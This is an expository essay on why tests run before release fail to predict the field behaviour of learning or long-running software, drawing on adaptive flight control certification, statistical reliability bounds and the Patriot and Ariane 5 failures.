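# Why tests before release do not predict the behaviour of systems that keep changing

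## What the assumption says and where it comes from

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Most testing happens before release and is meant to predict how the program will behave afterwards. For example, people test an autopilot on the ground to learn how it will fly. This prediction assumes that the autopilot will behave in the air as it did on the ground. Such an assumption is often safe enough to go unstated when a program does not change after release, but it is open to doubt when a system keeps learning.

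Suppose two simple flight controllers each measure how far the aircraft's nose is from the angle the pilot wants, then move the elevator (the hinged surface at the tail) by that error multiplied by a number called the gain. When tested, both have a gain of 2, so an error of 3 degrees makes each move the elevator 6 degrees. This is correct, and both pass. A month later, the same error occurs in flight. The first controller still has a gain of 2 and moves the elevator 6 degrees again. The second has been adjusting its gain to make its errors smaller. Its gain is now 2.6, so it moves the elevator 7.8 degrees, although nobody has edited the program. The new response may even be better than the old one, but the test only covered a gain of 2, so anyone who wants to know whether 7.8 degrees is safe needs other evidence.

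### State, determinism and learning in use

The second controller's *state* changed. A system's state is everything it has stored that affects its next output, including learned parameters and memory. Fixed controllers have state too. The most widely used design, the proportional integral derivative (PID) controller, responds partly to the running sum of its past errors, so earlier disturbances can alter its next command, but its gains do not change. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues at NASA (2005), describes fixed gains as a limitation of conventional controllers, because one that performs badly after start-up can only be corrected by stopping and re-tuning it.

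A system is *deterministic* if the same starting state and the same whole sequence of inputs always produce the same output. Both controllers in the example can satisfy that definition, including the one that learns. Usage varies between papers, though. *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods* (Sheldon and Mili, 2004) divides programs into deterministic and adaptive ones, as if the two words were opposites.

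In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on parameters that a training procedure has fitted to data. A *frozen model* is a trained model whose parameters no longer change in use. *Online learning* means updating the parameters while the model is in use, from the data it meets there. The update usually has a simple form, which Jacklin and colleagues give for flight controllers and which amounts to

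*T*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*ᵢ + *K* × *e*ᵢ

where *T*ᵢ is a parameter at step *i*, *e*ᵢ is the learning error (typically the gap between what the sensors measured and what the model predicted) and *K* sets how strongly each error counts. The gain in the example could have crept from 2 to 2.6 by many small steps of this kind. Each step depends on an error, and each error depends on what happened in flight. So the value after a month depends on the controller's *operating history*, the sequence of inputs and feedback it has received since somebody started or released it.

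Systems range from frozen to fully changeable. In *Validation for AI and Autonomous Systems*, a research review for the US Defense Department, Sitterle, Collopy and Petrillo (2019) put systems that developers train and then field "as is" at one end, systems that keep their algorithm but update their parameters from new data further along, and systems that may change the algorithm itself in the field at the far end. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) uses a familiar case of online learning, chatbots that learn from their conversations with users, to explain why such software is awkward to test. Mathematically, an ordinary program is a function from inputs to outputs, while a learning program is a higher-order function that takes in data and produces a function. Existing techniques for designing test data suit ordinary programs. A tester who tries an input on a learning program is testing whichever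 function the data so far have produced.

### The requirement in aviation certification

The *duplication assumption* is that a system will behave the same way in the field as it did under test. Its clearest early statements come from aviation, where a regulator must approve flight software before an airline can use it. Before approval, the software goes through verification, which establishes that the code does what its designers intended, and validation, which establishes that the finished software meets its requirements.

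In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants the approval, or certification. The standard at issue is DO-178B, published in 1992 by the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, a private association. Jacklin and colleagues read DO-178B as requiring careful documentation of the verification and validation process, and as requiring software to behave in service exactly as it did in that process's tests. They added that the standard contains no explicit guidance for adaptive systems, so engineers generally expected certification of learning systems to be very difficult. They also reported the counterargument that adaptive software is deterministic. In *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, presented to a meeting of control engineers a year later, Jacklin (2006) called it an important certification concern that fielded software "duplicate its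 behavior as tested".

This assumption is an interpretation of DO-178B rather than its wording. The standard is mostly about process. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) condensed its guidelines into 25 topics, such as a verification plan, test cases, source code and problem reports. He did not present the list as complete, but none of the topics is a demand that behaviour in the field match behaviour under test. That demand seems to be the reason for the other guidelines, because test results are of little use to a regulator if the software on the aircraft behaves differently from the software that was tested. The standard is not strictly compulsory, since the FAA allows developers to show compliance by other means. But Jacklin notes that nobody has defined those means, so the industry generally treats the guidance as a requirement.

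Jacklin and some developers of airborne software disagreed about how hard it is for adaptive software to comply with the guidelines. Jacklin marked six of his 25 topics as more difficult for adaptive systems, including defining requirements and choosing test cases. The developers answered that they could satisfy every guideline with the methods they already used. He agreed that they could write all the documents, but objected that DO-178B has no measure of whether such documents are adequate and that regulators had no earlier approval to compare them with. As of 2008, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil airspace. The question was still open when the agency published its own report, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, in 2016.

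Researchers outside NASA made a more general claim about testing itself. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004), in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, argued that traditional testing and proving cannot certify online adaptive systems, because those methods rely on assumptions that do not hold for such systems. Sheldon and Mili attribute this to the function of an online learner, which "evolves over time", so an analyst cannot work it out by reading the code. Liu, Cukic, Fuller and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, add that the data a network learns from significantly affect how the system then behaves, a result they credit to earlier formal work on certain families of neural networks.

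"Cannot" is a strong word for what these arguments support. They show that testing the function a learner computes today does not test the function it will compute next month. They do not rule out other kinds of evidence, and Sheldon and Mili, writing in the same year, thought insights from traditional verification could still help in building methods for adaptive systems.

In *Runtime Certification*, John Rushby (2008), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, wrote that traditional certification requires the software, its context and the supporting evidence to be open to scrutiny in their final, completed forms. He placed the difficulty in a longer trend, in which developers had been finalising software later and later, moving that point from design to integration, then to loading, then to runtime. A learning controller is the extreme case, which Rushby's *Certifying for the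 Unexpected* places at the far point of a continuum. He thought it unproductive to treat a neural network as just another way of writing software and then apply DO-178B to it.

### Why flight control met the problem early

Aircraft designers wanted controllers that could learn in flight because a controller tuned for an intact aircraft has the wrong gains for a damaged one. If an aileron (a hinged wing surface that rolls the aircraft) stops working, the remaining surfaces and the engines may still be enough to fly with, provided the controller learns how to use them.

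*Gain scheduling*, a fixed method for handling changing conditions, was already in wide use. Engineers work out a separate set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations, store the sets, and program the flight computer to select among them by airspeed, altitude and so on. At any one condition, the controller is an ordinary fixed one that engineers can test at that condition. Jacklin thought that with a fine enough grid, the method could handle virtually any set of flight conditions defined in advance. But it cannot cover every kind of damage, because a control surface can jam at any angle or lose any fraction of its area. Listing every such failure together with every degree of engine damage and every upset attitude would take, in his words, "infinite sets of conditions".

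NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which flew on a modified F-15, was an attempt to do without the list. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, describes a design that pairs two neural networks. Engineers trained the baseline network in advance. The other learned in flight from the differences between the baseline network's figures for how the aircraft responds to its controls and fresh estimates of the same quantities. In a simulator, the researchers tested the system with the left stabilator (a movable tail surface) locked at 3 degrees and, in another case, with half the right aileron missing.

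The regulator wanted the evidence before the flight, but the controller had to learn during it. Other industries could mostly keep these two demands separate. Jacklin and colleagues put the time available for useful learning at as little as a few seconds. If the aircraft has just lost half an aileron, no engineer can re-test the controller between the moment it learns something and the moment it acts on it. Requiring strict duplication would also defeat the purpose, because a controller that behaved exactly as it did in its tests on an intact aircraft would not be adapting to the damage.

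### Three claims inside one assumption

"It will behave as it did in the tests" runs together three claims that can fail separately: that the system is the same, that its starting state is the same, and that the conditions of use are the same. A little notation keeps them apart. Write the output as

*y* = *F*(*s*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)

where *F* is the system (the code, the learning rule, the hardware), *s* is the state it starts from and the *u*'s are the inputs it receives in order. Determinism guarantees the same *y* if *F*, *s* and the whole run of *u*'s are all the same. It guarantees nothing when one of them differs.

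| Case | Same system? | Same starting state? | Same conditions of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, restarted, on a flight like the test flights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed controller, restarted, with a jammed aileron | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning controller after a month of ordinary flights | Yes | No | Yes |
| New release of the fixed controller, on a flight like the test flights | No | Yes | Yes |

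People most often misunderstand each other about the third row. An engineer can truthfully say that no line of the software has changed since certification, and a listener can take this to mean that the behaviour has not changed either. The table counts learned parameters as state, so the learning controller's *F* stays the same while its *s* changes. One could instead follow Rushby and count the parameters as part of the system's configuration, in which case learning changes the system itself. The elevator behaves the same under either classification, but the meaning of "the system is unchanged" differs, so anyone who relies on that statement ought to ask whether it covers the learned parameters.

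Developers can find it hard to ensure that a system always starts from the same state. Jacklin considered it reasonable to require that an adaptive controller behave predictably when given the same initial conditions and a specified input history. But he conceded that crews may need to restart the controller in flight, either because the system reboots or because the pilot decides to switch the adaptation on. The controller then starts learning from whatever state the aircraft is in.

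Sameness of conditions is a burden on every test, whether the system learns or not. Sheldon and Mili state it in general form: any method of checking software yields a result of the type

*P*(*S* ≥ *R* | *A*) = *p*

which reads as the probability *p* that system *S* meets specification *R*, given assumption *A*. For testing, *A* includes the condition that the test environment covers the operating environment, or is at least as demanding. To get from the cases somebody tried to the cases nobody tried, *A* must also include the condition that the test data represent the whole range of inputs, which they call "usually a doubtful proposition". If *A* is false, *p* may have been worked out perfectly well and still describe a situation the system is no longer in.

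### Behavioural and environmental drift

The claims can fail gradually through two kinds of drift. *Behavioural drift* is change over time in how the system responds to the same input, such as the learning controller's move from 6 degrees to 7.8. *Environmental drift* is change over time in the inputs the system receives or in what the right answers are. If the aircraft begins flying from high, hot airfields that the testers never considered, that is environmental drift, and it affects the fixed controller as much as the learning one.

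Environmental drift can greatly increase a frozen model's error rate even though the model still gives the same answer to every input as it did in testing. More of its answers are wrong because the mix of inputs has shifted or the correct answers have changed. The duplication assumption can therefore hold for each input but fail for the error rate, which is usually the figure people took from the test. In principle, environmental drift is easy to distinguish from drift in the system's behaviour. Testers can record the system's answers to a set of inputs and later run the same inputs through a copy of the current system. If the answers differ, the behaviour has drifted. If they match but complaints from the field are rising, the environment is the first thing to check.

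A similar division appears in later work on neural networks. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, observe that existing methods verify fixed networks before deployment, and describe two situations where this is not enough. One is an object detector for streaming video, which will receive images that were not in any training set. The other is a network that changes after deployment, such as one that predicts people's behaviour and adapts to each person. These situations match the two drifts only loosely, because an unseen image may not be a new kind of image. Images like it may have existed before the test, in which case the test missed them and nothing drifted.

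Real systems often show both at once. *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) uses the example of a body sensor network, a set of sensors that monitor a patient. Individual sensors switch on and off over time, which can change how the network responds to the same patient. The patient's health and the level of attention they need also change, so a response that was right in the morning may be wrong by evening.

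In an online learner, a lasting change in the environment also tends to cause a change in behaviour, because the update rule uses data from the environment to set the parameters that determine the next response. Liu, Cukic and colleagues warned that abrupt and abnormal changes are likely to produce learning behaviour that nobody has seen before, because no one can list all the environmental conditions in advance. A frozen model doesn't have this causal link, because its parameters stay the same after training even if the environment changes.

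## How testing a fixed program supports a claim about its use

Some programs can meet every condition in the duplication assumption. Nobody changes them after release, they start each use from the same state, and people use them much as the testers did. Because such a program is deterministic, it will respond to any input the testers tried as it did in the test. To predict its behaviour on other inputs, the testers need either an argument about coverage or a statistical inference from a random sample.

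### Replaying a tested input

In its ground test, the fixed controller moved the elevator 6 degrees for an error of 3 degrees. Because it is deterministic, it must do the same in flight if the program, starting state and whole sequence of inputs are the same. This *replay argument* requires no probability and no knowledge of how the program works. It also applies to failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) told European Space Agency suppliers in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* that a program that has failed on an input case will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault.

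The argument depends on how "input" is defined. Littlewood and Strigini include everything relevant in the outside environment and in the computer's internal state, so that the same input always gives the same output as long as the program does not change. If a control program reads two variables in each of 100 cycles and carries results from one cycle to the next, a single input case is the whole run of 200 values. Processor load and memory contents left by other programs can also be part of the input case. Programs often look non-deterministic because the testers did not observe one of these factors.

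NASA's Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space One probe without help from the ground, failed in this way. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) reports that it froze when NASA first put it in control of the probe, after a year of extensive testing. Two parts of the program that ran at the same time had deadlocked, so neither could continue until the other did. The timing that caused this had never occurred in the tests. The replay argument still holds, because the timing was part of the input case and so this case had not been tested, but the testers could not have known from the commands they sent which cases they had covered.

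Testers usually control the starting state by resetting everything before each run, but this is not always possible. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, mentions that the core of the Linux operating system deliberately leaves some memory uncleared at start-up, as a seed for its random-number generator. He repeats a story that somebody once "corrected" this by clearing the memory, and the generator stopped working properly. A correct copy of that system therefore doesn't start from a defined state.

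### Inputs that nobody tested

Replaying a test gives no information about inputs that nobody tried, and for most programs those are nearly all the inputs. Two sensor readings with 65,536 possible values each can form about 4.3 billion pairs. If a program reads both sensors once per cycle, the number of possible runs over 100 cycles has more than 960 digits.

Engineers in other fields can often reason from tested cases to untested ones. If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this reasoning fails for software because a program's output can jump between neighbouring inputs. For example, a program that works at 136 and 138 knots can fail at 137. They also explain that software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from an excess of some identifiable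 stress.

One response is to aim for coverage, by running at least one test for each group of inputs that testers expect the program to treat alike, or for each statement and branch in the code. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish this search for confidence from the search for failures, in which testers concentrate on a subroutine they suspect. Confidence from coverage depends on the inputs in a group really being alike. Suppose the controller has a line that divides by the airspeed minus 137. A test at 200 knots executes that line, and the coverage report marks it as covered, but the program still fails at 137. Testers cannot convert coverage into a failure rate without further assumptions, and Littlewood and Strigini set it aside as not relevant to the purpose of their guidelines for the space agency.

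The alternative is to draw test cases at random, with the probabilities they will have in use. These probabilities make up the *operational profile*, which *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) calls a quantitative description of how people will use a system. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* explains that developers list the system's operations (major tasks such as processing a fax call) and assign a probability to each. Musa's standard example is a telephone service called Fone Follower. In his 1999 slides, an answered voice call without a pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17 and a fax call 0.15. Testers who draw 3,000 cases from this profile should expect about 540, 510 and 450 of these calls, respectively. They also have to vary the details within each operation, such as the numbers dialled, as callers would.

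Random sampling from the profile finds faults with probabilities that match how often they will cause failures. It isn't the better method for every purpose, but it is the one that leads directly to an estimate of reliability. Some testing experts consider it an inefficient way to find faults, because a skilled tester can go straight to the difficult cases. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the number of faults found is a poor measure of improvement. They cite Adams's analysis of field data, which found that about 30% of the faults in the systems he studied would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of use. Removing dozens of those faults barely changes the failure rate.

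The claim also requires an accurate profile of how the program will be used. Aircraft makers already have realistic simulators, known as iron birds, and some developers can record how people use a similar product. Business software is harder to profile, because once people have the product, they find uses its designers did not imagine.

### From 3,000 passes to a failure rate

A deterministic program either always fails or always passes on a given input, but it still has a probability of failure in use because the selection of inputs involves chance. Let *q* be the total probability, under the operational profile, of all the inputs on which the program fails. If it fails only on one sort of fax call, and those calls make up one use in 2,000, then *q* is 0.0005. The testers do not know *q*, because they do not know which inputs make the program fail.

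A test drawn from the profile passes with probability 1 − *q*. If the draws are independent, the probability that *n* of them all pass is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose all *n* do pass. A large *q* would make that result unlikely, so the testers can look for the value of *q* at which its probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. We can simplify it by taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *q* is about −*q* when *q* is small. So *nq* is about 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*.

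| Tests, all passed | Exact 95% bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

After 3,000 passes and no failures, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no more than about 0.1% per use. Whether that is low enough depends on the use. A service with a million calls a day could satisfy the claim and still fail 1,000 times a day. According to Ladkin, a tester who wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10ˣ uses needs 3 × 10ˣ passes for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%.

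The 95% means that if *q* were above the bound, a clean run of *n* tests would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the chance that *q* is below the bound. Finding that chance requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about *q* and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach. If the prior treats every value of *q* as equally likely, 3,000 passes again give a bound of about 0.1%, but the two methods can differ greatly when the prior belief is strong.

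The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If their checks catch only 80% of wrong outputs, the bound for 3,000 clean tests rises to 0.125%.

### Where the failure probability must stay the same

The derivation raises 1 − *q* to the power *n*, which assumes that every test has the same failure probability *q*. Applying the bound to later uses assumes that they have this probability too.

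Suppose instead that the probability is *q*₁ in the first test, *q*₂ in the second, and so on. The chance of passing them all is then

(1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ)

Running *n* tests without a failure still limits the average probability of failure across those tests to about 3/*n*, but it does not limit the probability of failure in the next use. If 3,000 passing tests were spread evenly over 30 versions of a program, each version would have only 100 passes, and the bound on its own probability of failure would be about 3%.

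In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli noted that if the probability of failure changed over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each time of interest. For each estimate, they would have to put the system into a random state typical of that time and then give it random inputs. This takes more testing than when the probability is constant, and Butler and Finelli had already found even that case impractical to test for the most critical systems.

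For a fixed program, *q* stays constant if the mix of starting states and inputs does. Ladkin's best examples are protection systems in nuclear power plants that start from a given state, respond to readings over a short period and then reset, so each activation can count as one independent test. This holds even if the program uses memory within an activation. He describes a program that stores recent temperatures to detect a rapid rise, and shows that one can split it into a part that calculates the rate of rise and a part that acts on that rate and needs no memory.

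An operating system that runs for weeks is much harder to fit into this scheme. In a scenario Ladkin calls common, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours and wants to claim fewer than one failure in ten million hours. That is enough hours, but they may not be interchangeable, since the risk just after start-up can differ from the risk deep into a sequence of events that ends in failure. Counting each run from start-up to shut-down as one test would remove that objection, but probably no two runs have had the same inputs, and Ladkin concludes that the future inputs would have to be exactly those in the logs. That seems too strict, because the bound only requires future runs to come from the same distribution. His practical doubt remains, though, because it is very hard to show that the distribution is the same from logs in which no run is repeated.

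### What the result assumes

Sheldon and Mili's conditional form, *P*(*S* ≥ *R* | *A*) = *p*, includes these conditions in the claim. In the telephone example, *S* is the program as tested, *R* is the requirement that it fail in no more than one use in 1,000, and *p* is 0.95 on the Bayesian reading. *A* stands for all the assumptions behind the calculation, and the 0.95 is valid only if they are true.

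One part of *A* is that the test environment is at least as demanding as the field. This is easy to check for the beam, where more weight is more demanding. Software rarely has such a scale. Heavy traffic is not always more demanding than light traffic, for example, because a timing fault could appear only when traffic is light. For the 3/*n* bound, a safe way to meet the condition is to make every failing input at least as likely in the tests as in use. The testers do not know which inputs fail, so in practice they try to match the whole operational profile.

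A mathematical proof also depends on assumptions. In principle, it can establish correctness with probability one, but only if the real environment fits the one in the proof. Sheldon and Mili wanted a common notation partly so that engineers could combine results from different methods. If meeting one requirement is statistically independent of meeting another, the probability that a program meets both under *A* is the product of the separate probabilities. An engineer who multiplies a test result by a proof result therefore has to check that both hold under the same *A*.

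Littlewood and Strigini discuss a way to include doubt about *A* in the final figure. Give *A* a probability of its own, and cautiously assume that the system fails whenever *A* is false. Suppose the failure probability is 0.1% if the test conditions match the field, and there is a 99% chance that they do. The overall figure is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011

or about 1.1%. Most of that comes from the 1% doubt. A million more clean tests in the same environment would not bring it below 1%, since they provide no evidence about whether the environment is right.

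As computing has become cheaper, developers have been able to run more tests. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that developers could now simulate very large numbers of them. Doubts about the test equipment and the *oracle* (the person or program that decides whether an output is correct) then become more important than the number of tests.

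### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

A bound of one failure in 1,000 uses is far too weak for a flight control system. A common requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that figure covers only one of the many systems on board.

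Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure of such a system is about 10¹⁰ hours, so with one copy on test, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years, and a good estimate needs more than one failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

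Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result from the Bayesian side. For an observer with no useful prior belief, the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will survive another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has about a 99% chance of surviving a ten-hour flight, but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. For a 50% chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours, the observer must already have seen 10⁹ hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. A strong prior belief in the program's reliability could reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that belief. In one example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours must more or less believe from the start that the median time to failure is a million hours in order to believe it after the test.

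One possible way around the problem is faster testing, which helps if the program receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing for the same target. But a flight control system typically receives ten or more inputs per second, and its designers cannot do much to reduce that rate.

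Developers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Later repairs improve reliability less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure at that point, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the repair are not quite evidence about the repaired program.

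Redundancy can reduce the testing needed if separately written versions of a program fail independently, but Butler and Finelli object that nobody can justify assuming they do. If three teams write the same program separately, a voter can take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. A few million tests per version would then support a claim of that failure rate. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million input cases and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard, and different teams go wrong on the same ones. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly brings back the original testing problem.

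The numerical limit these results set depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, complaining that even sympathetic readers credited them with general limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Designers can sometimes make a system safe without needing an extremely low failure rate from its software. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so other mechanisms had to provide the rest of the safety. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands.

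Engineers still disagree about how to certify software, given that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The aviation software standard sets no numerical requirement for failure probability, on the grounds that available methods could not produce trustworthy figures. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini bluntly paraphrased this position as "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Supporters of the standard have since cited the same infeasibility in its defence. Others reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think using them leads to self-delusion. By contrast, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, although it states elsewhere that the method can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.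 By Ladkin's figures, 95% confidence at that level requires 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument on at least one point, because refusing to state a probability does not reduce the uncertainty, and a regulator who approves an aircraft has in effect judged the risk low enough. But Littlewood and Strigini's own numbers also mean that most of the confidence in such software has to come from sources other than testing.

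### What a passed test establishes

Sheldon and Mili distinguish two conclusions testers can draw from a successful test. The first is that the program is correct for the cases it passed, which usually make up a very small specification. The second is that the program is probably correct for the full range of cases the tests were meant to represent, if the tested cases were a representative sample.

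If the telephone service passes 3,000 tests drawn from an accurate profile, its developers can say that it will handle those cases correctly whenever the same state and inputs recur. They can also say, with 95% confidence, that it will fail in no more than about one use in 1,000 as long as the program, its starting states and the profile stay the same. They cannot say that it has no faults, because a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 uses has about a 74% chance of causing no failures in 3,000 tests.

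## How a fixed program can still behave differently in the field

Developers can keep a program the same by not editing it, but they have less control over its state, which changes while it runs, and its conditions of use, which depend on other people. A missile battery failed in 1991 after its state had changed, and a rocket failed in 1996 because its software had not been used on that kind of flight path before. Investigators published enough detail to follow both failures step by step.

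### The clock in the Patriot battery

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery (a radar with launchers for shooting down aircraft and missiles) was protecting the air base there, but it did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

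When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be at the next look, using its speed and the time since the last detection. It then processed only the signals from that area, called the range gate. The computer continued to track the object if it appeared there, but the battery lost the missile if the gate was in the wrong place.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, starting from zero when the crew switched the system on. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers (temporary stores for numbers) had only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that keeping 23 digits after the binary point gives

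0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

which is too small by about 0.0000000954. Each tick of the clock therefore lost that fraction of a second. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million ticks, so the total loss is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO lists the error and the resulting shift of the range gate for several running times:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
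|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the last figure would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much. Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more. Israeli crews had recorded a 20% shift after 8 hours, which puts the limit at about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

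Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both clock readings are too small by one part in a million, the difference between them is also too small by only one part in a million. He found that when programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The program was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

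The Patriot is only a partial example of unchanged code, because the Army modified its software six times during the conflict. On Skeel's account, one of those modifications made a previously harmless rounding error harmful. After that, the system's behaviour changed without further edits, as the same version could track a Scud in its first few hours but not on its fifth day.

In the notation *y* = *F*(*s*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ), the clock count is part of the state *s* when the Scud appears. One could also start the sequence at switch-on and treat every tick as an input. The field run was then much longer than the designers expected. They thought crews would operate the battery for only a few hours before moving it, but in Saudi Arabia and Israel the Army generally kept the batteries in permanent positions.

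The Army knew about the problem before the attack. It received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. A restart might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

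### Leaks, timing faults and restarting

Errors can also build up while a program runs, which engineers call *software ageing*. A common cause is a memory leak, a fault in which a program reserves memory for a task and doesn't release it afterwards. Suppose a server has 4,000 megabytes free and loses one megabyte per 1,000 requests. A test of 100,000 requests uses 100 megabytes, and the server passes. In the field, at one request per second, it runs out of memory after about 46 days.

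Short tests can also miss timing-dependent faults, such as the deadlock that froze NASA's Remote Agent. If the timing that triggers a fault occurs once in 10 million operations, a test of 100,000 operations has about a 1% chance of producing it. A system that performs a million operations a day should produce it about once every ten days, even if the chance per operation stays the same.

A restart often helps because it resets the clock, frees the leaked memory and ends the deadlock. The program returns to the state in which testing began, so the test results apply again until it has run for longer than the tests did. A Patriot crew that restarted every eight hours would have kept the clock error below 0.028 seconds.

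However, restarting does not remove the underlying fault, so the same deadlock can happen again an hour later. It also does not correct errors in saved files and databases. Some systems cannot be safely interrupted. A Patriot battery is useless for the minute or so it takes to restart, and a rocket's navigation unit cannot easily recalculate in mid-flight which way the rocket is pointing.

### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

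The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was a failure in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

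Part of the software aligned the unit before lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this part kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need it, but the developers kept it because they did not want to change software that worked well.

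One of the values this function calculated depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted that value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after the start of main engine ignition the value became too large to convert, which caused an error. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error.

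The back-up unit had the same software and was measuring the same motion, so it had shut down a fraction of a second earlier and could not take over. The rocket's main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket, and its self-destruct system worked as intended.

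The developers had identified seven variables at risk of conversion errors. They protected four but left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true on Ariane 4 for the variable that depended on horizontal velocity. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data.

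Ariane 4's successful flights were no evidence about this fault, because the value could not reach the limit on an Ariane 4 trajectory. Another thousand such flights would not have revealed the fault, yet on the Ariane 5 trajectory it was close to certain to cause a failure.

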